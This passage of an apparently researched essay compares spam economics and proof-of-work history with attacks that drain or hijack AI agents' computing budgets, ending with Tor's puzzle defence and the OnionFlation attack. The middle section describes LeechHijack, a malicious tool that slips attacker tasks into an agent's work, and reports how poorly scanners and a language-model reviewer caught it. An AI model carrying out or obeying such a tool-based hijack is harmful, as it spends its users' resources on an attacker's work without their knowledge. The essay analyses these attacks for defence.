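| Domain name | Under $1 when bought in bulk | Minutes |
| Hijacked computer | Half a cent to 20 cents, depending on the region | Available on demand |
| Merchant bank account | Set-up fees, plus any money the old bank keeps | Days or weeks |

The old bank can keep a large sum. If a customer disputes a charge and the shop has vanished, the shop's bank has to cover the refund, so banks commonly hold back about 10% of a risky merchant's revenue for 90 to 180 days. With a 180-day hold, a shop with sales of $1 million a month could have $600,000 held at the bank, and could lose all of it if the bank closed the account over a complaint of criminal activity.

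Companies whose products the shops were copying soon began to use this weakness. They would order from a shop to find out which bank took the payment, then complain to Visa or Mastercard, which could fine the bank. In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) tracked the results by placing orders with 40 sales programmes over two years, including new orders after an account had stopped working. Nearly every account named in a complaint stopped working within 30 days.

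| Next order after an account stopped working | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Paid through the same bank | 36% | 11% |
| Paid through a different bank | 46% | 69% |
| No further order succeeded | 18% | 21% |

Complaints barely changed how often sales stopped altogether. They mainly forced programmes to leave their banks. McCoy and colleagues thought the move could still be very expensive, since the money left behind could in many cases exceed $1 million.

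The campaign against counterfeit software was more successful. Savage (2013), a member of both research teams, dates the start of Microsoft's complaints to November 2011. According to his slides, 90% of the programmes folded, new ones shut down quickly, and the remaining sellers refused to handle Microsoft products. *Priceless* attributes this to the manufacturer's persistence in pursuing every programme and each new account a programme opened, which left banks no reason to take such clients. One of the four banks that had handled these payments was also caught up in an unrelated banking crisis at about the same time, but it had processed only seven of the researchers' software orders.

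The pharmacies were more profitable and faced less consistent pressure, and many survived. Even so, one of their advertisers wrote that "Visa is burning us with napalm" and complained of mass declined payments.

Sellers also adapted to this. McCoy (2016) describes payment processors that screened orders and shared blocklists to keep out investigators' test purchases. Nobody could identify the bank without those purchases. The screening may affect the figures above, because a shop that refused a researcher's order may still have been selling to everyone else.

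Payment pressure also hurt vDOS, a website that sold subscriptions to denial-of-service attacks, which knock a target offline. After researchers and police disrupted its access to PayPal, the site switched to Bitcoin. In *Undermining Cybercrime*, Pandey, Brunt and McCoy (2017) examined its leaked database and found that customers who had used regulated payment services were unlikely to switch too.

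Blocking senders and filtering messages forced spammers to send more messages for each sale, but hijacked machines sent the extra messages almost for free. A bank willing to take spammers' business was much harder to find, so losing one hurt them more than blocking or filtering did.

### $20 billion in costs, $200 million in revenue

*The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) estimates that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the shops they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide, or about $1 for every $100 society lost.

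The cost estimate includes several kinds of harm. Rao told the radio programme Marketplace that people waste time deleting spam and lose legitimate messages to their filters (Wood, 2012, *The surprising economics of spam*). The paper, as quoted by the New Statesman, adds the price of anti-spam services and of servers, which needed more than five times the capacity they would have without spam. The revenue estimate draws on work by computer scientists who infiltrated spammers' operations.

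The revenue figure of $200 million a year fits the evidence from Storm. *The Economics of Spam* (2012), a post on the Conversable Economist blog by an editor of the journal that published the paper, puts spam at about 100 billion messages a day. At that volume, the revenue is about $5.50 per million messages, compared with $7.86 for Storm's pharmacy campaign. But the two figures aren't fully independent if the same infiltration work informed both. The evidence was also thin. When Kanich, Weaver and colleagues set out to estimate spammers' revenue in *Show Me the Money* (2011), they described existing knowledge of how much customers ordered as "poor at best".

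The cost figure is less certain. Digitopoly's *Is SPAM a public policy problem?* (2012), by an economist who discussed the paper at a conference, explains that the users' share is the number of messages that get past filters multiplied by the cost of dealing with each one. A small change in the time or wage assumed for each message therefore changes the total a lot.

The ratio of 100 to 1 also compares American costs with worldwide revenue, though the paper is inconsistent about this. Its abstract gives the $20 billion as an American cost, but the passage in the New Statesman gives it as a worldwide one. If the abstract is right, the worldwide ratio must be higher than 100. Digitopoly puts the spammers' gain at about $300 million, which would lower the ratio to about 67. It is safest to treat 100 as an order of magnitude. The $200 million also overstates the spammers' gain, because it is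 revenue before expenses.

### When draining an agent breaks even

The same accounting works for an agent. Let L be the victim's loss from one attack, v the attacker's gain for each dollar the victim loses, and c the attacker's cost. The attack is worthwhile if

v·L > c

Zhang and colleagues priced 69 attack sessions in *Persistent Billable State*, and the average cost to the victim, L, was $0.82. Rao and Reiley's totals give a v of about 0.01 for spam, meaning that spammers earned about one cent for every dollar they cost others. At the same ratio, an attacker on an agent would earn about 0.82 cents per session, so the attack would pay only if each session cost the attacker less than that.

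This break-even cost is low, but it is about 100 times what a spammer paid to send an email, which was 0.008 cents at $80 per million. An attacker who could reach agents as cheaply as spammers reached inboxes would make money even if only one attempt in 50 succeeded.

Attacks by content usually have a large fixed cost and almost no cost per session. Suppose an attacker spends F dollars gaining control of a document service, and agents then run n sessions that use it. The condition becomes

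n·v·L > F

With the same v and L, an attacker who spends $1,000 needs about 122,000 sessions to break even. A service used by thousands of companies might provide that many before anyone noticed the problem, but a small one probably wouldn't.

The break-even cost depends heavily on L. The average of $0.82 reflects how many times the researchers happened to run each kind of attack.

| Session | Average loss (L) | Break-even cost at v = 0.01 |
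|---|---|---|
| Direct attack | $1.43 | 1.43 cents |
| All priced attacks | $0.82 | 0.82 cents |
| Delayed attack | $0.53 | 0.53 cents |
| Scheduled attack | $0.34 | 0.34 cents |
| Any attack that reaches a 10-cent cap | About $0.10 | 0.10 cents |

The last row shows that a spending cap can deter attackers as well as limit the damage. The cap leaves c unchanged but cuts the reward for an average attack by about seven-eighths. The attacker who spent $1,000 on the document service would then need a million sessions.

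The value of v is much harder to justify. When someone bought pills from a spam email, the spammer got part of the money, but when an agent reads 600,000 unnecessary tokens, the money goes to the model provider. An attacker who only wastes tokens has a v of zero and loses money however little the attack costs. To profit, the attacker needs some other way to gain from the victim's loss.

### Rivals and extortionists

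A competitor is unlikely to gain much from the victim's bill, but it could gain from an outage. In the earlier example, an attacker could use up the agent's $3,000 monthly cap with 30,000 ten-cent sessions, shutting it down for the rest of the month. If some customers then switched to the competitor and brought in $5,000 of profit, the competitor could spend almost 17 cents per session and still come out ahead. That is about 20 times the break-even cost for an average session at spam's rate of return.

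L now includes lost sales, which can be much larger than the token bill. A competitor who does this also risks a lawsuit or prosecution, which c should include.

Some attackers don't need to make money. Someone with a grudge might attack a company's chatbot, much like the hackers who advertised companies' toll-free numbers as sex lines. People paid vDOS to disrupt other people's services, although the site's records don't necessarily show why. For such attackers, v is what the victim's suffering is worth to them, which could well exceed 1.

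An extortionist threatens to run up the agent's bill unless the victim pays. Suppose a company could lose $20,000 and agrees to pay $2,000 to avoid it. The extortionist gets a tenth of the threatened loss, ten times the spammer's rate, and may have to carry out only a small part of the attack as a demonstration. However, the company can lower its spending cap or switch off the agent for a while, and it won't pay more than those options would cost. Extortion therefore makes most sense against a company that can't do without its agent.

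Extortionists also have to collect the money. Cutting off card payments would probably hurt them less than it hurt vDOS, because vDOS's customers could stop buying, while a company under attack has a strong reason to work out how to pay in Bitcoin.

### Stealing the work instead of wasting it

Computing has a market price, so a thief who uses or sells the victim's computing can have a much higher v than an attacker who wastes it. The simplest method is to steal the key to a model account, which security researchers call LLMjacking. If the thief would have bought the same tokens anyway, v is 1. A practitioner quoted by InfoQ thought $14,000 of use was possible before an alert arrived. If the thief sold that access at a tenth of the list price, it would bring in $1,400, and v would be 0.1.

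A thief with the key calls the model directly, bypassing the host's checks on context size, tool calls and session cost. Only a cap at the provider will stop these requests. The thief also has a reason to keep the account working, and so may spend slowly instead of exhausting the cap on the first day.

Thieves can also take computing power without a key. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, warns about an MCP feature called sampling, which lets a tool's server request text from the host's model. A malicious server could use sampling to run its own work on the victim's quota. Unit 42 says the risk arises because the feature relies on trust and lacks strong built-in controls.

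*LeechHijack* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), by a different team from *Persistent Billable State*, tested a tool that does this through its ordinary results. The tool normally works as advertised. When triggered, it fetches a task from the attacker and passes it to the agent as if it were part of the job. The agent solves the task and calls the tool again, and the tool sends the answer to the attacker. It then returns the result the agent first asked for, and the agent carries on with the user's request.

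Each stolen task generally used more than 6,000 tokens, many of them to reread the context, and on average cost 18.62% as much as an ordinary request. A session's total token use didn't always rise, because the interruption sometimes led the agent to finish the user's task by a shorter route. On one set of tasks, Gemini 2.0 Flash used an average of 78,106 tokens without the attack and 71,965 with it. A limit on session cost would be unlikely to catch a theft this small.

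The stolen tasks were multiple-choice exam questions. The average success rate of 77.25% in the abstract comes right after a list of four model families, but it covers only DeepSeek, across three kinds of agent. When all four models were tested in the same agent, the share of stolen tasks completed ranged from 43.6% for Gemini to 75.6% for GPT-4o. All four models answer more than 80% of such questions correctly when asked directly.

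This makes the thief's return lower than it first appears. At the Claude Opus 5.5 price, 6,000 input tokens cost the victim 2.4 cents. If the attacker could have bought the answer directly with 200 input and 200 output tokens, it would have cost just under half a cent, so v is about 0.2. Wrong answers reduce v further. The researchers suggest asking several victims the same question and taking the most common answer, but with three victims v would fall below 0.07. That is still higher than spam's 0.01, although an attacker who spent $1,000 on building and promoting the tool would need more than 200,000 useful answers to recover the money.

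Detection was unreliable. Two programs that scan tools for security problems found nothing specific to the attack. The researchers also had a language model review the full record of each session. When asked to look for a hidden attack, it caught 61% of hijacked sessions and wrongly flagged 5% of honest ones. When asked to look for work unrelated to the user's request, it caught almost every hijacked session but also flagged 81% of honest ones.

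### Has anyone made money this way?

There is very little evidence that anyone has profited from draining agents. *LeechHijack* ran its attack only in its own test environments. Of the real incidents described earlier, the closest to an attack involved hobbyists who gave an agent pointless work and had nothing to gain financially.

Stolen credentials may be an exception, but their place on OWASP's list doesn't show how much thieves earn.

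The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that attacks are rare, since victims may not notice a modest attack or may keep quiet about it. But it means nobody has measured v for agents the way Kanich and colleagues measured sales for spam. The break-even cost of 0.82 cents is what an attacker could afford under one assumption, and it can't be used to predict how many attacks will happen.

### No sender to charge

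The owner of a mail server or a public chatbot can demand something from a stranger before accepting a message. If meeting the demand cost the attacker more than v·L per request, attacks for profit would stop.

In an attack by content, the victim's own agent requests the web page or tool result, so the same demand would fall on the victim. The host could refuse to read the result, but it would first have to identify it as malicious. Other parties that deal with the attacker, such as the registry that lists a tool or the company that serves a page, could impose a cost, but they have less reason to try because they don't pay the victim's bill.

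The experience with spammers' banks suggests looking for something these attackers would struggle to replace. In an attack through an approved tool, that is probably the tool itself. If operators disconnect a compromised document service, the attacker has to take over another one that agents already use, which should be much harder than registering a new domain. Thieves who resell stolen access need a way to collect payment, as the pharmacies did. A rival who only wants to cause an outage doesn't need one, and an attacker who puts decoy puzzles on ordinary web pages can replace a blocked page at almost no cost.

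## Could proof of work have stopped spam?

Even a tiny charge per message would have made Storm's pharmacy campaign unprofitable, but nobody had a practical way to collect money from everyone who sends email. Proof of work requires computing time instead. The sender's computer has to solve a puzzle before the recipient's computer accepts a message. If the puzzle takes a second, someone who sends 50 emails a day will hardly notice, while a spammer who sends a million needs almost 12 days of computing.

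### A price in computing time

Dwork and Naor (1992), in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, proposed using proof of work against spam after one of them came back from a short holiday to 241 messages. They wanted mass mailing to require a lot of computation, without charging people money to send a note to a friend.

Their puzzle, which they called a pricing function, has to be moderately hard to solve and easy to check, and solving many of them must not reduce the work per puzzle. They rejected one candidate because a sender could prepare once and then solve every later puzzle quickly.

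The simplest proposed puzzle uses square roots. The sender's program condenses the message, the time and the recipient's address into a number x, then looks for a number y whose square leaves the remainder x when divided by a large prime. With a prime of the suggested length, finding y takes at least about a thousand multiplications, while checking it takes one. Since x depends on the address and the time, the answer works for only one recipient and soon expires.

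Requiring senders to solve a puzzle for every recipient would also have stopped honest bulk mail, such as a conference's call for papers. Dwork and Naor therefore designed two other puzzles with a secret shortcut. A central authority would keep the shortcut and sell cheap solutions to bulk senders, and the fees could go to the recipients. Users could also list frequent correspondents, whose mail would need no solution.

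### How a Hashcash stamp works

Adam Back proposed a similar system, Hashcash, in 1997 without knowing about Dwork and Naor's. It needs no central authority. The sender attaches a short line of text, called a stamp, to each message. Back's manual for the program, available as Debian's *hashcash*, gives this example:

`1:24:040806:foo::511801694b4cd6b0:1e7297a`

| Part of the stamp | Meaning |
|---|---|
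| 1 | Version of the format |
| 24 | Difficulty, in bits |
| 040806 | Date (6 August 2004) |
| foo | Recipient, normally an email address |
| Empty | Space for extensions |
| 511801694b4cd6b0 | Random text that keeps different senders' stamps distinct |
| 1e7297a | Counter |

The sender's program fills in everything except the counter, tries a value for the counter, and runs the whole stamp through a hash function, which here turns any text into 160 bits that look random. If the first k bits are all zero, the stamp is finished. Otherwise the program changes the counter and tries again. According to Back (2002), in *Hashcash*, no method is faster than trying one value after another.

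Each bit has an even chance of being zero, so an attempt succeeds with probability 1/2^k, and the search takes 2^k attempts on average. At the default difficulty of 20 bits, that is 1,048,576 attempts. Each extra bit doubles the work, so the 24-bit stamp above takes almost 17 million attempts, or about 25 seconds on a 3 GHz Pentium 4, a fast home computer in 2004. About one stamp in 20 takes more than three times the average number of attempts.

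The recipient's program needs only one hash to check the stamp, however hard the stamp was to make. It also checks the address and the date, and looks the stamp up in a record of stamps it has already accepted. Without that record, a spammer could reuse one stamp to send the same person a thousand messages. Stamps expire after 28 days by default, so the program can delete old entries.

Back pointed out that someone who wants to overload a mail server could still spend a year computing stamps that are all valid on the same day. One remedy is to include something unpredictable in each stamp, such as that week's winning lottery numbers.

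### Fast and slow computers

The same puzzle can take hundreds of times longer on an old computer than on a new one. In *Email Path Verification (hashcash benchmarks)* (2003), a member of an anti-spam mailing list timed Hashcash on several Macs. The fastest tried 270,000 hashes a second and the slowest 1,000. A 20-bit stamp would therefore take about four seconds on the fastest Mac and 17 minutes on the slowest, a wait the tester thought a patient user might accept.

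Memory-bound puzzles were an attempt to reduce this gap. They make the computer look up values at unpredictable places in a large table, so it spends most of its time waiting for memory. Memory speeds vary much less between computers than processor speeds do. Dwork, Goldberg and Naor designed such puzzles, on which the fastest machines were only about four times as fast as the slowest.

This makes the charge fairer to people with old computers. It does nothing about a spammer who controls a great many computers.

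### How hard would the puzzle have to be?

In *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (revised September 2004), Laurie and Clayton considered a simple scheme in which every email needs a solved puzzle. They tried to calculate how difficult the puzzle would have to be to stop spam.

They started with an estimate of 72 billion emails a day, 65% of them spam. That left 25 billion legitimate emails, or about 100 for each of the internet's 260 million computers. They attributed 40% of the legitimate emails to mailing lists, which they exempted from proof of work, so the average computer had to be able to send 60 emails a day.

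Their first calculation looks for the difficulty that makes spam unprofitable. If each puzzle takes C seconds, a computer can solve 86,400/C of them in a day. Let p be what the spammer earns per message and K the daily cost of the computer, both in cents. The spammer loses money if

C > 86,400 · p/K

Laurie and Clayton put K, the daily cost of running one computer, at 200 cents. A $500 computer that lasts 1,000 days costs 50 cents a day, electricity costs 25 cents, and the internet connection costs at most another 25. The remaining dollar is for labour, assuming one person runs 100 computers and wants to earn $100 a day.

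Spammers were charging their clients about 0.005 cents per message, and at that price a 2.2-second puzzle would be enough to stop them. But they had once charged 0.1 cents, and Laurie and Clayton thought they could do so again if proof of work pushed prices up. At 0.1 cents a message and one sale per 33,000 messages, advertising costs about $33 per sale. Some sellers could afford that, including one whose fake medicines cost $2.50 to make and sold for $59.95. To stop spam at 0.1 cents a message, the puzzle would have to take 43.2 seconds, which would limit each computer to 2,000 messages a day.

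The second calculation assumes that spammers use hijacked computers and pay nothing for them, so the only limit on spam is how many puzzles those computers can solve. Laurie and Clayton wanted to reduce spam to 1% of legitimate email, or 250 million messages a day. If spammers control a million computers, each must be limited to 250 messages a day, so each puzzle has to take 346 seconds.

If proof of work took nearly six minutes per message, an average computer would need 5.8 hours to send its 60 legitimate emails. Reducing spam to 0.1% of legitimate email would require limiting each computer to 25 messages a day, fewer than the average legitimate user sends.

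### Which honest senders would have been caught?

An average doesn't show how much email the heaviest senders send, so Laurie and Clayton examined a large British internet provider's logs for about 50,000 customers on one weekday. They left out one customer whose machine a spammer was using, four with a virus, and 145 whose faulty settings sent email in loops.

| | Making spam unprofitable | Holding back hijacked computers |
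|---|---|---|
| Time per puzzle | 43.2 seconds | 346 seconds |
| Limit per computer | 2,000 a day | 250 a day |
| Limit for an honest sender with a slow computer | 500 a day | 250 a day |
| Customers over the daily limit | 0.62% | 1.56% |
| Customers over the hourly limit | 5% | 13% |

The limit for slow computers is lower in the first column because spammers who buy their own machines would choose fast ones. Laurie and Clayton did not make this adjustment in the second column, because hijacked computers come in all speeds.

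The hourly figures matter because spammers can solve puzzles around the clock, while many people turn on a computer, send their email and turn it off. A limit of 250 a day is about 11 an hour, and Laurie and Clayton's slides from July 2004 show that 13% of customers exceeded that rate. In the same slides, only 1% exceeded 73 an hour, so the 5% in the paper probably allows for slow computers.

Exceeding the hourly limit is less serious than exceeding the daily one. Someone who wrote 20 emails in an hour would have to leave the computer on for almost two hours to send them, which is annoying but possible. But for the 1.56% of customers who exceeded the daily limit, nearly 800 of them, the queue of unsent email would grow every day they sent that much. Some of them ran mailing lists and might have qualified for an exemption, but others were probably businesses that had to write to many people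 individually.

### How much depends on the assumptions?

The profit calculation depends heavily on p. Laurie and Clayton's slides mention a campaign for playing cards showing wanted Iraqis that earned half a cent per message on its best days. At that rate, the puzzle would have to take 216 seconds. Storm's pharmacy campaign, four years later, earned about 0.0033 cents per message that a mail server accepted. Even if all of that were profit, a 1.4-second puzzle would have been enough to put a spammer who had bought their computers out of business.

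Storm's operators hijacked their computers instead of buying them, but the formula still works if K is the cost of getting and keeping them. Suppose a hijacked computer costs 10 cents, which is within the range of prices Levchenko and colleagues found, and lasts ten days before its owner cleans it up. K then falls from 200 cents a day to 1. This cancels most of the benefit of Storm's low earnings, so the puzzle has to take about 285 seconds.

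The second calculation depends just as directly on the number of hijacked computers. A million was a reasonable guess in 2004, when one blocklist listed 1.2 million machines with one kind of insecure setting and 1.4 million with another. Estimates of how many machines a single virus, MyDoom, had infected ranged from half a million to three million. The puzzle would have to take 17 minutes if three million computers were hijacked, and nearly an hour if ten million were. At nearly an hour per email, an average legitimate user's computer could no longer send its 60 emails a day.

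Laurie and Clayton assume that hijacked computers work 24 hours a day, but many belong to honest senders who turn them off after sending their email. If these computers were on for eight hours a day, a puzzle that takes 115 seconds would limit each one to 250 messages a day. The honest sender's limit would rise from about 11 emails an hour to 31.

Their target is also demanding, because it requires proof of work to get rid of nearly all spam by itself. They note that the best commercial filters already kept spam down to 6% of legitimate email. Suppose providers had kept those filters and added a 58-second puzzle. A million hijacked computers could then send 1.5 billion messages a day instead of 47 billion. If the filters still stopped about 97% of spam, the spam that got through would amount to 0.2% of legitimate email. The average computer would spend less than an hour a day on puzzles.

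A simple rule requiring a proof-of-work puzzle for every email might have been useful alongside filters in 2004. It would have been hard to keep useful, because the puzzles would have to get harder in proportion to the number of hijacked computers. With ten million of them, each puzzle would have to take almost ten minutes to have the same effect.

Mailing lists have to be exempt because, at 346 seconds per recipient, a newsletter with 10,000 subscribers would take one computer 40 days to send. Laurie and Clayton assume that someone who writes to a list solves one puzzle, and that subscribers accept whatever the list sends. A spammer could then reach every subscriber to an unmoderated list by solving a single puzzle.

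The volume of list email is also uncertain. A Berkeley project estimated 100 million messages a day, while Laurie and Clayton's estimate of 40% comes to 10 billion. They counted any sender who wrote to more than about ten of the provider's customers as a list, which could include businesses that write to people individually. If they overcounted list email, the average computer sends more than 60 emails that need stamps, and the scheme looks worse.

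### Could an easier puzzle have worked?

Back thought that even a modest puzzle would slow spammers down. In *will spammers early adopt hashcash?* (2004), Back quoted the Hashcash FAQ, which estimates that a hijacked computer on an ordinary home connection could send 25 separate messages a second. It could reach 700 recipients a second by sending a mail server one copy of the message for every 100 addresses. Hashcash requires a separate stamp for each recipient, and a fast home computer could make only two 20-bit stamps a second. That would slow the spammer by a factor of at least 10 and at most 350.

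These figures compare the number of stamps a hijacked computer could produce with the most messages it could send. At the provider Laurie and Clayton studied, hijacked computers sent an average of 21,000 messages a day, or about one every four seconds. A fast processor making two stamps a second could produce 172,800 a day, more than enough for all the spam a typical hijacked computer sent.

A 24-bit stamp would have done more, but members of the Hashcash mailing list doubted it was enough. In *Speed problem with 1.03 on Mac G4*, one of them calculated that a fast machine could still stamp about 9,000 emails a day, and warned that a thousand hijacked machines like it would be a big problem. They didn't know how to make a harder puzzle acceptable to ordinary users.

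### Charging only some senders

In *Proof-of-work analysis* (2004), Back replied to Laurie and Clayton that senders could be required to solve a puzzle only when they wrote to someone for the first time. A system called CAMRAM worked this way. If 6 of the average computer's 60 daily emails went to new people, it would spend 35 minutes a day on 346-second puzzles, instead of the 5.8 hours needed if every email required one. Spammers would be spared less work, because most of their recipients never reply.

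Back also saw the main difficulty with this. An online shop constantly writes to new customers, so it would have to buy more servers or get each customer to approve its address in advance. But a spammer could forge an approved address, or hijack someone's computer and write to that person's regular correspondents without solving anything.

In *The Economics of Proof-of-Work* (2007), Debin Liu proposed setting the puzzle's difficulty by the sender's record. New senders and those recently caught sending spam get a hard puzzle, and everyone else gets an easy one. Liu simulated this with a filter that recognised 99% of spam and misjudged 1% of honest email. Spammers spent an average of 349 seconds per message, about what Laurie and Clayton had asked for, while honest senders spent 52 seconds.

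This is an improvement. At 52 seconds of computation per email, an honest sender's computer could send about 1,660 emails a day, and according to Laurie and Clayton's slides, only 0.13% of customers sent more than 1,750. But 52 seconds is still a long time for an honest sender's email. With a filter that misjudges one of these emails in a hundred, the time is probably so long because each mistake also increases the computation required for the emails that follow.

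The simulation also assumed that filters were 99% accurate, the top of the 92% to 99% range that vendors advertised. A newly hijacked computer starts with its owner's good record, and Liu assumes that someone will detect the hijacking within several minutes. If the easy puzzle took no time, an option Liu considers, a computer sending 25 messages a second could send 7,500 in five minutes, as many as Laurie and Clayton's limit of 250 a day would allow in 30 days.

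In *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange*, also published in 2007, Gardner-Stephen wanted to avoid keeping records on senders. The receiving server would read each message and require an hour of work only if its filter found the message suspicious. With a filter that is right 99.9% of the time, an honest email would take an average of 3.6 seconds of work. A computer could therefore send about 24,000 honest emails a day, while a hijacked computer could send only 24 spam messages a day.

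Gardner-Stephen calculates that ten million hijacked computers would then send 24 million spam messages a day, but at 24 messages each they would send 240 million. That is roughly one message for every two internet users, rather than the paper's one for every 20. Even 240 million a day would have been a very large reduction.

The bigger problem is that a spammer can skip the puzzles. A computer that sends 25 messages a second makes more than two million attempts a day. If the filter misses one in a thousand, about 2,160 get through without any work, 90 times as many as the computer could send by solving puzzles. Gardner-Stephen suggests temporarily blocking any computer that repeatedly skips the puzzles. This would help at a busy server, but a spammer can spread the attempts across thousands of servers. To stop that, the servers would have to keep a shared record of senders, which the proposal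 was meant to avoid.

The work would also be spread unevenly around the average of 3.6 seconds. Filters don't make mistakes at random, and a legitimate newsletter that looks like an advertisement might seem suspicious to most of them. If every server flagged a newsletter with 10,000 subscribers, its sender would have to do 10,000 hours of work. Gardner-Stephen suggests that such senders write less like spammers, or send only a link.

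The proposal would most clearly benefit honest people whose email a filter would otherwise reject. They could get it delivered by leaving a computer running for an hour. But Gardner-Stephen hadn't yet built the system, and it required changing the protocol that mail servers use to communicate.

### What became of the stamps

Back's more modest plan in 2004 was for filters to treat a valid stamp as a sign that a message was legitimate, without penalising messages that lacked one. This can keep filters from mistaking legitimate email for spam, and it doesn't require everyone to adopt stamps at once, but it doesn't stop spam. Back expected spammers to start using stamps eventually.

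SpamAssassin, an open-source spam filter, adopted this approach and gave stamped messages a bonus. The mail reader for the text editor Emacs also supported stamps, although its manual, GNU's *Hashcash*, noted that ideally everyone a user wrote to would support the scheme.

Microsoft built a similar system, called "postmarks", into Outlook 2007. According to *How Outlook E-mail Postmarking helps reduce spam* (2017), apparently a copy of Microsoft's help text, Outlook ran its own spam filter on each outgoing message and computed a postmark only if the message looked like spam. It also skipped recipients in the organisation's address book. Most users' computers would therefore seldom have had to compute one. According to Microsoft's *How to Enable or Disable Outlook E-Mail Postmark Validation*, its mail server took a valid postmark into account when it scored an incoming message. A missing or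 invalid postmark did not affect the score, so spammers could leave it out without penalty.

Outlook 2010 no longer created postmarks, according to Microsoft's *Discontinued features and modified functionality in Outlook 2010*, which gives no reason. Office Watch's *Postmarking your emails Outlook* attributes the change to faster computers, which made postmarks quick to produce. Faster computers are probably not the whole explanation, because Microsoft could have made the puzzle harder, though people with old machines would then have waited longer to send mail.

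SpamAssassin kept its Hashcash support for much longer. In *Remove HashCash support from trunk* (2019), the developer Henrik Krohns proposed deleting it from the next major version and doubted that anyone had used it "even 15 years ago". Another developer didn't know what it did. Nobody in the discussion defended the feature, and Krohns removed it the same day, although the code stayed in the older 3.4 series. The discussion records developers' impressions, not usage statistics.

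In a 2018 email titled *Proof of Work is the worst way to do a BlockChain*, John Levine wrote that nothing important had changed since Laurie and Clayton's paper. He also recalled Dwork agreeing at a conference that proof of work was too easy to get around, though this account is second-hand. By 2018, large mail providers had found other ways to judge senders. Microsoft announced in 2016 that its cloud filtering service relied mainly on authentication, the reputation of senders' addresses and domains, and detecting spam campaigns.

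## Does proof of work do better against today's bots and agents?

Email stamps died out, but proof of work has come back elsewhere. The anonymity network Tor uses it against floods of connections, and many websites use it against AI crawlers. Researchers have also proposed puzzles that an agent's language model has to solve.

### Puzzles that appear only under load

Tor hides its users' locations by passing their traffic through a chain of volunteers' computers. An onion service is a website or other service that people can reach only through Tor, which hides the service's location too. News organisations use onion services to receive documents from whistle-blowers. To connect, a visitor's software sends a short introduction request, and the service responds by building a connection through several of the volunteers' computers. This takes much more work than sending the request, so a flood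 of requests can overload the service. The service can't block the attackers' addresses because Tor hides them.

The Tor Project introduced its proof-of-work defence for onion services in August 2023. Each service publishes a suggested effort, which is roughly the number of attempts a visitor's puzzle should take. This is normally zero, so visitors solve nothing, but the service raises it under an attack. According to the Tor Project's *Common protocol*, the service then queues requests and serves those with the highest effort first. Every five minutes, it raises the suggested effort if requests that met it are still waiting, and cuts it by a third if the queue is almost empty. A puzzle takes 5 to 30 milliseconds at first and up to about a minute in a heavy attack, according to the project's announcement, *Introducing Proof-of-Work Defense for Onion Services* (pavel, 2023).

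This avoids two of the problems with puzzles for email. Honest users do no work when there is no attack, and nobody has to choose the right difficulty in advance.

In *Onions Got Puzzled*, Lee, Kim and Kang (2025) tested the defence by flooding their own onion service for 24 hours from 30 processor cores. Without puzzles, most honest visitors waited longer than the 90 seconds Tor's browser allows, but with puzzles they waited only a few seconds longer than usual.

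### Raising the difficulty for everyone

Lee, Kim and Kang then found a cheaper attack, which they call OnionFlation. The attacker tricks the service into raising the suggested effort so high that honest visitors can't solve the puzzles in time. The costs below are based on Amazon's prices for rented machines.

| What the attacker sends | Effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A burst of hard requests just before the five-minute review | Effort rises from 0 to 27,636 | $1.20, once |
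| Many easier requests, so that the service discards half its queue | Effort rises from 0 to 12,770 | $2.80, once |
| A few requests with no puzzle solved | Effort stays high | $0.10 an hour |
| Hard requests, with the resulting connections left half-open | Attacker takes about 85% of the remaining capacity | $2.00 an hour |
| Hard requests at the full rate (plain flooding) | Service is overloaded | $478.90 an hour |

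The first attack works because the service checks whether hard requests are waiting only at the moment of the review, so it doesn't matter if the queue was empty until then. The second exploits an error in the formula for the new effort, which divides the total effort of all requests by the number the service handled. Discarded requests count in the total but not in the number handled, so the result is too high. The third works because the service lowers the effort only when few requests are waiting, so a long queue of easy requests keeps it from falling.

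Visitors' software never attempts a puzzle with a difficulty above 10,000. Even at that difficulty, the average wait on a desktop computer rose from about 10 seconds to more than 30, and about a tenth of attempts failed. On two phones, the average wait exceeded the 90-second limit.

At the same prices, the 30 cores that disabled the unprotected service would cost about $1.44 an hour. An attacker who knows about OnionFlation therefore pays about as much to attack a service with puzzles as one without. The puzzles still help people with fast computers. Most of them get through unless the attacker also ties up the connections.

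### Inflation or congestion

Simple changes to the rule didn't help much. With four of them combined, inflating the effort still cost only $25.90, plus 50 cents an hour to keep it high. Lee and colleagues argue that resisting inflated effort conflicts with resisting congestion. An attacker can inflate the effort cheaply if the service reacts strongly to short bursts of requests, but if the service ignores them, an attacker can clog it for much of each five-minute period without making the next attack any harder.

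They express this with a function β(α), where α is the share of the period that the attack lasts. β is the new suggested effort divided by the effort of the attacker's own puzzles, and its maximum is γ. They measure resistance to congestion by the area under β, and resistance to inflation by the area between β and γ:

∫β(α)dα + ∫(γ − β(α))dα = γ, with both integrals running from 0 to 1

Any gain in one is an equal loss in the other, but the proof of this is less informative than it looks, because the two measures add up to γ by definition. A more convincing reason for the conflict is that Tor can't send a visitor an individual puzzle before it has built a connection. It can only announce a single difficulty to everyone every few minutes, so it has to estimate from a short burst whether a long attack has begun.

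Lee and colleagues' own rule averages the load over the whole period. An attacker would then have to spend about $383 an hour to raise the effort to the 10,000 limit, 80% of the cost of plain flooding, but the service would react more slowly to short attacks.

Tor's developers have drafted a similar change. *Updating the Proof-of-Work Control Loop* (Aptekar-Cassels, 2025) proposes a rule that gives a request the same influence whenever it arrives and prevents easy requests from keeping the effort high. It would also cap the effort at 10,000. The proposal explains why this should stop three of the attacks but reports no tests, and it leaves the half-open connections for a separate fix. Aptekar-Cassels announced it on the developers' mailing list in May 2025 (*Proposal 362*). Nobody had replied there 467 days later, though the discussion may have moved to the project's ticket system. The proposal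 is marked "Open", and Tor's specification still describes the rule that OnionFlation exploits.

Software projects have continued to adopt Tor's puzzles anyway. New installations of SecureDrop, a whistle-blowing program, turn them on by default, according to its *Tor Proof-of-Work Defense on the Source Interface*. Bitcoin Core, the main program for running a Bitcoin node, added support in March 2026, according to Bitcoin Index's *Bitcoin Core Enables Tor Proof-of-Work Defenses for Hidden Services*.

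### Stolen machines, again

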